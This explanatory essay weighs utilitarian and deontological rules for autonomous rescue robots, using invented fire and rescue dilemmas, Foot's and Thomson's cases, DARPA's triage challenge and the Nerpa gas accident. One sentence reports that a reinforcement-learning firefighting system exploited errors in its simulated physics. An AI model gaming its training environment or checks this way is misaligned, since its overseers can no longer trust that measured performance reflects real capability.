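# Saving the most people or keeping to moral rules: emergency decisions by autonomous robots

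## The dilemmas and the robots that might face them

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and selects its own actions, for at least part of a task, without a person directing each one. Engineers are developing these robots for fires, collapsed buildings and other emergencies with many casualties, where help is scarce and time is short. In such emergencies, somebody may die whatever the robot does. Its program then has to favour one outcome over another, and people disagree about how it should do so. Some think the robot should save as many people as it can, while others think there are things it must not do to one person even to save several.

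Two invented cases illustrate the disagreement. In the Fire case, one person is in Room A and four are in Room B. The robot can stop the fire by flooding A with extinguishing gas, but this kills the person in A, who is otherwise safe. If it does not flood A, each person in B dies with probability 0.7. In the Rescue case, the robot can save either one person in Room A or four in Room B, and the others die.

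The two cases involve the same numbers of people, but the robot plays a different part in the deaths. In the Fire case, the robot is the only danger to the person in A. In the Rescue case, all five people are already in danger, and a robot that goes to B only withholds its help from the person in A. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm, or between causing a harm and failing to prevent one. A robot that floods Room A does harm, while a robot in the Rescue case allows harm wherever it goes. The Fire case resembles the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram from several people towards one.

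Real fire crews would look for an alternative, such as getting the person out of A before releasing the gas. The cases rule out such alternatives so that people who disagree about what the robot should do cannot be disagreeing only about tactics.

### Outcomes and rules

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. Deontology is a family of theories on which the rightness of an action depends at least partly on duties and rules rather than results. The two suggest different instructions for a robot.

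Under the maximising rule, the robot chooses the action with the best expected total outcome for everyone affected. In these cases, that is the action with the fewest expected deaths, calculated by adding up each person's probability of dying. A constraint is a moral rule that forbids a kind of action, such as killing an innocent person, even when breaking the rule would lead to a better total outcome.

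For the Fire case the sum is short:

- Flood Room A: 1 × 1 = 1 expected death.
- Do not flood Room A: 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 expected deaths.

Flooding saves 1.8 lives on average, so a robot following the maximising rule would flood, but a constraint against killing the innocent forbids it. Someone who accepts the constraint can agree with every figure in the calculation and still object to killing the person in A.

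The 2.8 expected deaths are an average, and very different situations can produce the same average. If the fire will either overrun all of Room B or miss it entirely, there is a 30% chance that nobody in B would have died and that the robot killed the person in A for nothing. If instead each person's fate is independent of the others', the chance that all four would have survived is below 1%.

In the Rescue case, four people die if the robot goes to A and one dies if it goes to B, so under the maximising rule it should go to B. The constraint against killing does not apply, since the robot kills no one either way. A deontologist could still reject the maximising rule, for instance by holding that each of the five has an equal claim to a chance of rescue.

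The maximising rule differs from utilitarianism. A utilitarian cares about well-being in general, which could include how long the survivors go on to live or how many people grieve for the dead. A fire service could adopt the maximising rule for its robots while rejecting utilitarianism as an account of the rest of morality. Deontologists usually care about outcomes too. A constraint rules out some actions, but a deontologist can still want the robot to save as many people as possible with the actions that remain.

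### True dilemmas and hard choices

In everyday speech, a moral dilemma is any painful choice between bad options. Philosophers often use the term more strictly, to mean a situation where every option is wrong. A closely related definition is a conflict between two obligations, neither of which overrides the other. A hard choice, by contrast, has a right answer, though that answer may be difficult to find or terrible to carry out.

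Under the maximising rule, the Fire case and the Rescue case are both hard choices, but each has a right answer. The robot should flood A in the Fire case and go to B in the Rescue case. Many defenders of constraints also think the Fire case has a right answer, which is to leave the person in A alone. It is a true dilemma only for those who think that flooding A wrongs the person there and that holding back wrongs the four people in B.

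One argument that true dilemmas exist starts from guilt. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Guilt seems fitting whichever child she picks, and a natural explanation is that either choice is wrong. Sceptics answer that the fitting response is regret, which a person can feel about a terrible event without having done wrong. With a rescue robot, the guilt or regret would fall to people such as its designer, who sets the decision rule before anyone uses the robot, and its operator, who supervises or commands it during the emergency.

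The best-known argument against true dilemmas combines two principles. The first is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The second is that duties add up, so an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. If the robot in the Rescue case ought to rescue the person in A and also ought to rescue the four in B, then it ought to rescue all five. It cannot, so at least one of the supposed duties is not a duty. Defenders of true dilemmas have to reject one of the two principles or reply that the argument fails when the conflict is between prohibitions. The Fire case would be such a conflict if morality forbade both flooding Room A and leaving the four to the fire.

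Designers have to decide what a robot will do before this debate is settled. A theory on which every option is wrong gives the robot no instruction, and a robot without an instruction usually stays where it is. In the Fire case, staying put is one of the two disputed options and the one that keeps to the constraint, so a default of doing nothing when in doubt settles the case in the constraint's favour. In the Rescue case, the same default is worse than either option because all five people die, and almost nobody would defend it.

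### What rescue and firefighting robots do in 2026

The best-documented recent test of rescue robots is the Triage Challenge, a three-year competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need help and how likely they are to survive when there isn't enough help for everyone. Its scenario is the first minutes after a disaster or attack, when the first medics on the scene have too many wounded to examine everyone promptly.

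DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), which governed the final in November, treat triage and navigation separately. Triage software had to find people, identify the casualties among them, assess their health and assign each a triage category with no human help. Team members could not mark a casualty on an image, or confirm or reject a category the software proposed. The navigation rules were more flexible, and on some courses a team could steer its machines by remote control or carry the sensors by hand. To reach the last stage, in which machines worked alongside medics, a team had to show full autonomy for at least 60% of each run through three of the four earlier tests. Every team also had to be able to take manual control in an emergency.

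The rules barred any part of a system from touching a casualty or clearing rubble, and medics gave all the treatment. In the stage with medics, DARPA scored teams partly on how quickly and accurately the machines located and categorised casualties, and on how many severely injured people the medics treated in time. Teams also earned points for correctly identifying who should leave on the first evacuation vehicles.

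A University of Maryland team, RoboScout, won the top prize of $1.5 million. *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026), an article from the university's own news service, describes the team's drones and four-legged robots, which carry colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones. The machines look for victims, measure heart and breathing rates, and check for signs such as blood loss or amputation. The team's software uses these observations to infer each casualty's triage status and evacuation priority. Medics then see colour-coded pins on a tablet map and go to the casualties in greatest need.

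RoboScout's robots rank victims, but they do not choose between them as the robot in the Rescue case does, by reaching some people and leaving others. A medic who follows the pins and has time for only one more casualty will go to the person the software ranked higher. The medic can depart from the ranking, but may have little other information in the first minutes. How often medics would depart from the ranking with real patients is still unknown, because actors and manikins played the casualties in the final.

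The organisers present the technology as support for medics. Tech Briefs' *Inside DARPA's Push to Reinvent Battlefield Triage* describes practical tools that leave humans in control. A speaker in Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions* favours keeping people involved because triage judgements often vary a good deal from one person to another. But disagreement between medics is also an argument for a consistent machine. The same video also describes a limitation of the robots in the challenge, which do not roll a casualty over to feel for blood on the back, as a medic often will.

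Firefighting robots raise the issue earlier, when a team of machines decides which fire to tackle. *Blaze-Battling Bots Ahead*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports on a system from Griffith University in Australia in which ground vehicles divide the work among themselves. The researchers trained the software by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. Training started with one robot finding its way, then moved on to several robots getting around obstacles, and then to a team putting out several fires. The robots learned to split into groups when there was more than one fire, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

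In a hybrid test with one real vehicle, simulated teammates and simulated fires, the system reached and extinguished two fires in 99.67% of attempts. Because so much was simulated, the result is little evidence of how the system would perform in a burning building. ASME reports that the software at times exploited errors in the simulated physics, and that the real vehicle avoided passable ground because of tall grass and tried to drive over concrete pillars. The test involved no victims, but if people had been near both fires, dividing the robots between the fires would have divided help between the people, even if the software had no information about them.

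More machines of this kind are likely. In September 2026 XPRIZE (2026), a foundation that runs prize competitions, named the awardees of an $11 million wildfire contest. One of the contest's two tracks was for autonomous response. None of the projects described here gives a robot authority to kill one person to save others, or to decide by itself which victims receive help.

Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2021), in *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics*, reviewed the published work on the ethics of rescue robots and called it "scant and disparate". They found seven themes: fairness and discrimination, false or excessive expectations, the replacement of workers, privacy, responsibility, safety, and trust. Sacrificing one person to save several is not a separate theme, although it touches on fairness, responsibility and safety. Most of the studies used simulations or scenarios to anticipate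 problems. For *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue*, Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues instead held workshops with rescue workers on the values at stake and the conflicts between them. They too described the ethics of robot-assisted rescue as under-examined compared with that of military and medical robots.

### A fatal gas release

The Fire case depends on the assumption that the gas used to stop a fire can also kill a person in the room. An accident aboard the Russian nuclear submarine Nerpa shows that it can. On 8 November 2008, during sea trials in the Sea of Japan, the submarine's fire-suppression system sealed two forward compartments and filled them with gas. Gas of this type displaces oxygen and interferes chemically with combustion. According to the Russian news agency TASS, 20 of the 208 people aboard died and 38 more were poisoned. Seventeen of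 the dead were civilians from the shipyards that built and fitted out the submarine.

This was an accident. There was no fire, and nobody released the gas to save the rest of the crew. A navy spokesman said that the system "went off unsanctioned", the German broadcaster DW reported. Investigators soon accused a sailor of switching it on for no reason and said that he had confessed, according to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL. Juries acquitted the sailor and the submarine's former commander in 2011 and again in 2013, after a higher court had overturned the first verdict. The 2011 jury concluded that investigators had not proved that human action directly set off the system. Prosecutors said they would appeal against the second acquittal as well.

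The Fire case is also simpler than the Nerpa accident because it makes the death certain. In a real release of the gas, whether someone dies depends on equipment, warning and training. Submariners are supposed to keep breathing apparatus with them for protection against the gas, and most of those aboard the Nerpa survived. Former submarine officers suggested, in the report that RFE/RL carried, that there may not have been enough sets for nearly three times the usual crew.

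Earlier versions of the Nerpa's suppression system worked only on command from a console, but the ship reportedly had a new type that could also respond to smoke or heat by itself, one compartment at a time. An automatic suppression system could face the Fire case without looking like a robot or moving around a building, if it also had sensors to count the people in each room and a rule for acting on the count.

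## The case for saving the most people

A utilitarian would have the robot flood Room A in the Fire case and go to Room B in the Rescue case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) explains that utilitarians give equal weight to equal harms, whoever suffers them. The person in Room A loses their life if the robot releases the gas, but each person who dies in Room B loses just as much. If preventing one death is a strong reason to act, the robot has four equally strong reasons to prevent four deaths.

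For a utilitarian, being in the safer room is luck and gives nobody a stronger claim to live, so it is no objection that the person in A is safe until the robot intervenes. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) describe a similar view of hospital patients in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*. On this view, who arrived first makes no moral difference, so doctors should be prepared to take a ventilator away from a patient with poor prospects when someone with better prospects needs it.

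Utilitarians also deny that the robot avoids responsibility by doing nothing. In their view, people are responsible for whatever they can foresee and control, whether it results from an act or an omission. *Utilitarianism and Practical Ethics* opens a discussion of doing and allowing harm with John Stuart Mill's point that we can injure others by failing to act as well as by acting, and that we are answerable to them either way. On this view, a designer who programs the robot to leave the gas off has also made a choice, and the people who die in Room B are victims of that choice.

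### Why robots in particular

Few people would blame a firefighter for saving her own daughter instead of two strangers, freezing in the smoke, or turning back from a staircase about to collapse, even if more people died as a result. Love, fear and the wish to stay alive explain what she did. A robot has no daughter, does not panic and has no life of its own to protect. It also need not share other human tendencies listed by Savulescu and colleagues, such as growing numb to large numbers and caring more about one identifiable victim than about many anonymous ones. Defenders of saving the most people conclude that nothing would excuse a robot for saving fewer than it could.

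This argument is weaker than it looks. An owner could program an expensive machine to avoid damage, and a company could have its robot reach the company's own staff first, so a robot's design can reintroduce self-preservation and partiality. More importantly, an excuse matters only once we know which action was right. A robot that kills the person in A cannot plead love or panic either, so someone who accepts the constraint can conclude that a robot has no excuse for breaking it.

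The philosopher Christopher Grau (2010) notes in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, an expanded version of a 2006 article, that utilitarianism also has a more practical attraction for programmers and engineers because it makes right and wrong a matter of numerical calculation. He cites an earlier project that set out to design a "Utilibot".

### The calculation

In symbols, the robot gives each available action *a* a score and takes the action with the highest one:

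score(*a*) = v₁ × s₁(*a*) + v₂ × s₂(*a*) + … + vₙ × sₙ(*a*)

Here s₁(*a*) is the probability that the first person survives if the robot does *a*, and v₁ is the value the designer puts on that person's survival. The other terms do the same for everyone else at risk. If every v is 1, the score is the expected number of survivors. Expected survivors and expected deaths add up to the number of people at risk, so the action with the most expected survivors also has the fewest expected deaths.

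- Fire case, flood Room A: 0 + (4 × 1) = 4 expected survivors.
- Fire case, do not flood: 1 + (4 × 0.3) = 2.2 expected survivors.
- Rescue case, go to Room A: 1 survivor.
- Rescue case, go to Room B: 4 survivors.

The answer in the Fire case depends on how dangerous the fire is. Flooding kills the person in A, while holding back leads to an expected 4 × p deaths if each of the four people in B dies with probability p. The robot therefore floods whenever p is above 0.25. At 0.2 it would leave the person in A alone, even though the formula includes no penalty for killing itself.

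### Survival odds and the rescue in *I, Robot*

In both cases the larger group also offers more expected survivors, but this isn't always true. Suppose the robot can reach either one person, who would then have a 0.9 chance of survival, or two people, who would each have a 0.4 chance. Going to the one person gives 0.9 expected survivors and going to the pair gives 0.8, so under the maximising rule the robot goes to the one person. Over a hundred such emergencies it would save about 90 people, against about 80 if it always went to the pair. The difference is small, and if the pair's chances were 0.46 each, the robot should go to them instead.

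Savulescu and colleagues use the same reasoning for ventilators. If one kind of patient has a 90% chance of recovery and another has a 10% chance, treating the first kind saves nine people out of every ten treated rather than one. They also consider how long each patient needs treatment. If one patient needs a ventilator for four weeks and four others need it for a week each, the ventilator can save either one person or four. A rescue robot would face the same trade-off if one casualty took forty minutes to free and four others took ten minutes each.

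In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a robot decides whom to rescue by comparing chances of survival. After a car accident, it can save either Del Spooner, a detective, or a girl, whom *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) describes as a 12-year-old. The robot puts his chance of survival at 45% and hers at 11%, so it saves him and she drowns. Spooner distrusts robots from then on. He thinks 11% was more than enough and, as Time's *ROBOT* (2007) also recounts, that a human would have known to save the child. Each option could save at most one person, but the expected number of survivors is 0.45 if the robot chooses Spooner and 0.11 if it chooses the girl.

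Grau considers whether Spooner might simply think that the robot miscalculated. The girl had more years ahead of her, was probably capable of more joy than the grumpy detective, and may have had more people to mourn her. The extra years alone would probably not justify saving her. Spooner's chance of survival was about four times hers, so she would have needed more than four times his remaining years. If she could expect 70 more years and he could expect 40, saving her was worth 0.11 × 70 = 7.7 expected years and saving him was worth 0.45 × 40 = 18. Saving her would have been worth more only if he had fewer than about 17 years left. A utilitarian who wanted the robot to save the girl would also have to count her happiness or her family's grief.

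Grau doubts that this is what bothers Spooner, who seems to find the calculation itself offensive. Grau compares his reaction to an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams wrote that if the man first has to work out that morality permits him to save his wife, he has had "one thought too many". Mukerji, in *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, repeats the comparison but adds that not every moral philosopher will accept Williams's point. The comparison fits the film awkwardly because Williams's example depends on a marriage, and the robot had no special tie to the girl.

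### Lives, years or well-being

Instead of setting every person's v in the formula to 1, a designer could set it to the number of years they would live after rescue, so that the robot maximises life-years. To maximise well-being, the designer would also have to consider how good those years would be. Health economists approximate this with the quality-adjusted life-year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less.

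The choice can change who lives. In one version of the Rescue case, the person in Room A is 20 and has 60 years ahead, but with injuries that would reduce the quality of each year to 0.3. The four people in Room B are 85 and each have six good years left.

| What the robot maximises | Room A | Room B | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 1 | 4 | B |
| Life-years | 60 | 24 | A |
| Quality-adjusted life-years | 18 | 24 | B |

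Utilitarianism points towards the last row. According to Savulescu and colleagues, the number of deaths matters to a utilitarian only because of the length and quality of the life that each death cuts short. But utilitarians disagree about what well-being is. Some identify it with pleasure, others with getting what one wants, and others with a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. They would also count effects on people outside the two rooms, which could put a paramedic ahead of other casualties because she can go on to treat them. Savulescu and colleagues would go little further than this, since powerful people could easily abuse a general ranking by social worth.

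Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years may conflict less often in practice than the invented case suggests. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* reports a simulation of several protocols for allocating ventilators. On average, protocols that saved more lives also saved more life-years, and one based on age saved the most of both. The result may not apply to a burning or collapsed building. Younger patients can be more likely to survive on a ventilator, but a casualty's chances in a fire also depend on where they were standing.

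### The objection from age and disability

Old people usually have fewer years left, and some disabilities reduce a person's chance of surviving an injury. A robot that chose whom to save by life-years or survival odds would leave old and disabled people behind more often than one that ignored both. If it also considered quality of life, it could count a disabled person's survival as worth less even when their chances were just as good. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the civil rights office of the US health department cited "the equal dignity of every human life" in opposing what it called ruthless utilitarianism.

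*Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* argues that when we can rescue only one of two patients, each has their own reasons to value being alive, and we have no authority to judge whose interest in living is greater. If that is right, every v in the formula should be the same. This doesn't mean the robot should ignore survival odds, which measure how likely a rescue is to work, not how much the person's life is worth.

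In a utilitarian reply, Savulescu and colleagues argue that age itself never counts. If a younger patient would die sooner than an older one, the older one should have the treatment. This answers the charge of prejudice, but it won't help most 85-year-olds competing with a 20-year-old. They also reply that disabled people do not necessarily have lower well-being than others. They suggest that a wealthy country might set a cut-off where well-being is certain to be low, such as permanent unconsciousness. Where resources are scarcer or demand is much greater, they would allow a stricter cut-off, such as the ability to recognise and respond to other people, so some patients with cognitive disabilities would still lose priority.

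A better reply is that a rule against considering age or disability might have the best consequences overall, even if it sometimes saved fewer life-years. Savulescu and colleagues point out that many of the groups at risk are already disadvantaged, and a policy that added to their disadvantage could do more harm in the long run than it prevented.

A robot in a smoke-filled corridor also cannot look up anyone's medical history, so it would have to guess life expectancy from signs such as grey hair or a wheelchair. RoboScout's machines measure heart and breathing rates, which help predict whether a casualty will survive the next hour but are of little use in predicting whether they will live another twenty years. A utilitarian designer could reasonably give every life the same value and use only the survival odds that the robot can estimate. Frail people would still be at a disadvantage when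 their odds were worse. Utilitarians argue that ignoring the odds would lead to more deaths overall, but some critics would accept those deaths and choose whom to save by lottery.

### Rule utilitarianism

So far the robot has made a new calculation in each emergency. Rule utilitarians instead judge an action by whether it fits the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. These rules might include a firm ban on killing one person to save others, even though the ban would lead to 1.8 more expected deaths whenever the Fire case arose.

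According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly any consequentialists recommend calculating the consequences of each act as a general way to make decisions. People often lack the necessary information, and gathering it can take more effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, especially when they are biased or in a hurry. And if everyone knew that others would break a promise or assault someone whenever they calculated that it would do more good, people might stop trusting one another. Philosophers disagree about how far trust would break down.

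A robot may be less prone to bias and mistakes in arithmetic, but the worries about information and trust remain. If people knew that the machine in their building might gas an occupied room, some might hide from it or switch it off. If the Fire case arose once in every thousand fires, and this distrust led to two deaths over the same thousand, the ban would save slightly more people than would die because of it. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how a utilitarian could support the ban without thinking that killing is worse than letting die.

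The philosopher Richard Hare thought people should follow simple rules in everyday life and under pressure, and work out what would do the most good when they have the time and the facts. A robot's designer can do this careful thinking in advance and give the robot a simple rule to follow.

A well-known objection to rule utilitarianism is that its rules will not stay simple. If killing the person in A would do more good, then a rule that allows killing only in those circumstances seems better than a ban. Once every such exception is added, rule utilitarianism recommends the same actions as calculating case by case. The standard reply is that people find complicated rules hard to learn and are tempted to invent excuses for using the exceptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a demanding code would do five units more good than a simple one once people had accepted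 it. But teaching it would use up seven units of good instead of one, so the simple code comes out ahead by one.

This reply is much weaker for robots. Once engineers have written and tested a complicated rule, they can copy it to a thousand machines with almost no effort, and a machine has no selfish motive to abuse an exception. Without the burden of teaching, the demanding code in the example comes out ahead by five. The utilitarian case for a firm ban then depends mainly on the robot's mistakes and the public's trust, both of which could change. If sensors improved and people came to accept a robot that sometimes sacrificed one person, a rule utilitarian would have to reconsider the ban.

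### Grau's argument

Grau asks whether robots should be utilitarians even if people should not. Williams and others objected that utilitarianism demands too much of people, because someone who must always do whatever is best for everyone has to be ready to give up their marriage, their friendships and the projects that make their life their own. Grau finds this a powerful objection for humans but thinks designers can avoid it with robots by building machines without such commitments. He suggests that it could be wrong to give a robot a human-like self and then require it to sacrifice what it cares about.

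The people whom the robot affects still have lives of their own. Grau follows John Rawls, who argued that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. One person may sensibly accept pain now for a greater benefit later, because the same person receives both. But when a doctor kills a healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others, their gain does not compensate the patient. Grau thinks this violates the patient's rights whether a human or a robot does the killing. He concludes that robots should not treat humans as utilitarianism would allow, although it may be a suitable theory for how robots without individual identities treat one another.

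Savulescu and colleagues answer one version of the complaint about separate persons, the worry that tiny benefits to a huge number of people could together outweigh somebody's life. They propose adding up only comparable things, such as lives. The Fire case already meets this condition. But their answer doesn't address Grau's main concern, because the patient in his example also dies so that others can live.

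A utilitarian can reply more directly that the people in Room B are separate persons too. If the robot leaves the gas off and they burn, the survival of the person in A does not compensate them. Someone bears an uncompensated loss either way, and counting each person's loss equally arguably takes each of them seriously. A utilitarian can also appeal to a rule against sacrifice to reject flooding and the doctor's killing, for the reasons already given.

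Grau's objection also challenges only part of the maximising rule. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* separates two parts of utilitarianism: promoting everyone's well-being impartially, and rejecting any moral rule that would limit this, including a rule against intentionally harming innocent people. Grau's appeal to rights challenges the second part. It gives no reason against going to Room B in the Rescue case or saving Spooner, since the robot attacks nobody in either case. To rule out flooding Room A, Grau must also claim that a person's right not to be killed is stronger than another person's claim to be saved.

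## The case for limits on what a robot may do

Deontologists who would leave the gas off argue that the person in Room A has a claim against being killed. The four people in Room B have claims to be helped, but their need does not cancel that person's claim. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's phrase that rights "trump" utilities, which means that doing more good overall is not enough to justify a killing.

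The philosopher Warren Quinn argued in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. In a central passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he tried to explain why one person's claim should prevail over other people's greater needs. Suppose others may kill you whenever they would gain more than you would lose, but not when your loss would be larger. Your refusal never makes a difference. Quinn thought that your body would then belong to the community, because it is yours only if your say over it can override the greater needs of others.

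The maximising rule works in just the way Quinn objected to. If the fire is mild enough, the robot spares the person in A, but their refusal to die for the others plays no part in the decision. Quinn's argument also makes consent important. If the person in A told the robot over an intercom to release the gas, the constraint would no longer apply.

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this does not show why the right against harm should come first, since people would also have some say over their bodies if morality gave priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that something belongs to you only if others may not harm it for their own ends and morality does not constantly require you to use it for theirs. People therefore need both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow some harm.

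A robot with no life of its own seems not to need permission to decline a rescue, but the person in Room A still needs the protection of the ban on killing. If Woollard is right, a robot could be required to attempt rescues that a human firefighter may decline, while the ban applies to both.

### Foot's gas and jeep cases

The Fire case closely resembles one that the British philosopher Philippa Foot described in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In her case, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom the staff cannot move. Foot thought the staff should not make the gas, and that if they did, the dead patient's relatives could probably sue successfully.

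She contrasted this with a case in which one patient needs a massive dose of a scarce drug to survive and five others each need a fifth of that dose. Foot thought the doctors should save the five. In both cases one patient dies and five live, but doctors who withhold the drug are choosing whom to help, while doctors who make the gas injure one person to help others. Foot called the duty not to injure people a negative duty and the duty to help them a positive duty. She held that the negative duty is generally stricter, so that even a parent with starving children may not commit murder to feed them.

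Foot draws the same contrast in her 1984 essay *Killing and Letting Die*, using two rescues by jeep. In both, rescuers are racing to reach five people before the tide drowns them. In one, they hear of someone in danger elsewhere, whom they cannot also save. In the other, someone who is "in no danger unless from us" is stuck on the narrow road ahead, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. Foot thought the rescuers may leave the distant person to die but may not drive over the one on the road. The robot in the Rescue case is like the rescuers who leave the distant person, while a robot that floods Room A is like rescuers who drive over the man on the road.

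Foot argued that we may sometimes let a fatal sequence of events run its course, but we may not start one. A robot can let a sequence run its course by acting, so a designer cannot program this constraint as an instruction to do nothing. Suppose a robot is spraying water to keep a fire out of Room A, and then turns its hose on Room B. The robot has acted and the person in A dies, but the fire kills them, and they lose only the protection the robot was giving them. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that people have a weaker claim to life they would have only with the agent's help.

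Flooding Room A with gas is a clear case, but others are harder to classify. Woollard finds Foot's account promising but incomplete, because it doesn't explain what makes something part of a fatal sequence. For example, a robot that wedges open a fire door might be removing a barrier or feeding the fire, depending on how one describes it.

### Three principles in the Fire case

The distinction between doing and allowing is only one of the principles that deontologists use to decide when an agent may cause a death. These principles lead to different answers about the gas, and about a second option in which the robot opens a vent so that the fire moves from Room B to Room A. Suppose venting it would be as certain as the gas to save the people in B and kill the person in A.

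| Principle | Flood Room A with gas | Vent the fire into Room A |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising rule | Required | Required |
| Doing and allowing | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless diverting a threat is an exception |
| Double effect | May be permissible | May be permissible |
| Redirecting and creating threats | Forbidden | May be permissible |

Double effect concerns harm that an agent foresees but does not intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four traditional conditions. The action must be acceptable in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the reason for accepting the harm must be serious enough. Plausible versions also require the agent to look for a less harmful alternative, but the Fire case has no such alternative.

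Releasing gas to put out a fire is acceptable in itself, and the plan would work equally well if Room A were empty. If the person there found breathing apparatus and survived, the robot would have no reason to go in and kill them. Foot made the same point about a tram driver who steers towards one man to avoid hitting five. If the man survives by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver does not get out and kill him. Preventing 2.8 expected deaths could be a serious enough reason to cause one, so double effect may permit flooding.

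Double effect would forbid the robot to block a smoke duct with the person's body, because that plan depends on having the person there. Quinn (1989), in a second paper also called *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that the special wrong is presuming that the victim is available for one's purposes. Under this version, the test is whether the plan uses the person, which may be easier to check in a robot than an intention. Researchers have programmed versions of double effect.

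Critics reply that an agent can describe almost any death as a side effect. Foot imagined trapped cavers who use dynamite on a man stuck in the exit and claim that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. The gas raises a milder version of this problem because it displaces the oxygen that both the fire and the person need. The robot needs to deprive only the fire of oxygen, so the death is easier to separate from the plan than in the cave. But philosophers disagree about how close a harm must be to the means before it counts as intended.

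Foot's main objection to double effect was the case of the hospital gas. The patient's death from the fumes is a side effect that helps nobody, yet making the gas still seems wrong. A defender can reply that double effect never made a harm permissible just because it is a side effect, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the common misunderstandings of the doctrine. But then some other principle has to explain why making the gas is wrong. The number of deaths cannot explain it, because the tram driver also kills one to spare five.

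Foot's own explanation of the tram case was that the driver will kill somebody whichever track he takes, so he should kill as few people as possible. Thomson challenged this with a case in which the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from five people and towards one. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so throwing the switch means killing one person instead of letting five die. Thomson still thought it was permissible, but she ruled out a surgeon killing a healthy person for his organs, as Grau later did. She used the name "trolley problem" for the puzzle of why the bystander may act when the surgeon may not.

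Thomson answered that the bystander redirects an existing threat, while the surgeon creates a new one. She tested this with two variants of Foot's hospital. In one, a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and staff can hold it up only with a mechanism that releases lethal fumes into another patient's room. Thomson thought they must not use it. In the other, fumes from the building next door are already drifting towards five patients, and staff can deflect them towards one. She thought they may do this. Flooding Room A is like operating the ceiling mechanism, and venting the fire is like deflecting the fumes. Foot accepted a similar exception. She thought we could not start a flood to stop a fire, but could divert a flood to where it would drown fewer people.

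Thomson added that the means of redirecting the threat must not violate the victim's rights. The robot could open a vent but could not drag the person from A into the path of the fire. It is less clear whether the robot could break the person's door to reach the vent, because Thomson was not sure that a bystander may trespass on the victim's land to reach the switch, although others told her that this was clearly permissible. Her principle also applies to something that will do harm whatever the agent does. The fire in B may harm nobody, so her verdict on venting is less certain than her verdict on the trolley.

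### Equal numbers and different verdicts

Whether the robot uses the vent or the gas, the person in A dies so that others can live. A utilitarian can fairly ask why that person should care whether the threat that kills them is old or new. Thomson admitted that she was not clear why redirected threats should be an exception, and in 2008 she abandoned the exception. She argued that because few bystanders would turn the trolley onto themselves, they may not turn it onto a stranger, just as they may not steal someone's wallet to give to charity. William FitzPatrick replied that morality does not demand such extreme self-sacrifice, while the reasons for limiting the damage remain. This exchange does not fully apply to robots, because they have no lives to give up.

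The distinction between doing and allowing has also been criticized. James Rachels compared two men who each set out to drown a young cousin in the bath. One drowns the boy, while the other finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The two men seem equally wicked, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Foot replied that the man who leaves the boy in the water breaks a strict duty to help a child, and nothing excuses him. A good reason not to help someone, such as the need to save five other people, can justify leaving that person in danger without justifying killing them. Quinn compared this to privacy. The police need less justification than ordinary citizens to enter your home, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a burglar's. Similarly, killing can be harder to justify than letting die even if an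 unjustified killing is no worse than an unjustified failure to save.

Kamm also argues from ties. If a trolley is heading towards five people and a bystander can only send it towards five others, she thinks the bystander clearly must leave the switch alone. If killing were no worse than letting die, either choice would be acceptable. The Fire case has a tie of this kind when each person in B has a 0.25 chance of dying. The maximising rule then gives the robot no reason to spare the person in A, though almost anyone would expect the robot to do so.

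These replies make a good case that two actions with the same death toll can deserve different verdicts, because the toll doesn't show whether the robot brought the danger to someone who was otherwise safe. The exception for redirected threats is less well supported, because its best-known defender could not explain it and later withdrew it. A designer who accepts constraints therefore has better grounds for forbidding the gas than for allowing the vent.

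### When the person in Room A will probably die anyway

Suppose the fire is already spreading to Room A, and the person there has a 0.95 chance of dying even if the robot leaves the gas off. Flooding still causes one death, but holding back would now lead to 0.95 + 2.8 = 3.75 expected deaths, so flooding saves 2.75 lives on average instead of 1.8.

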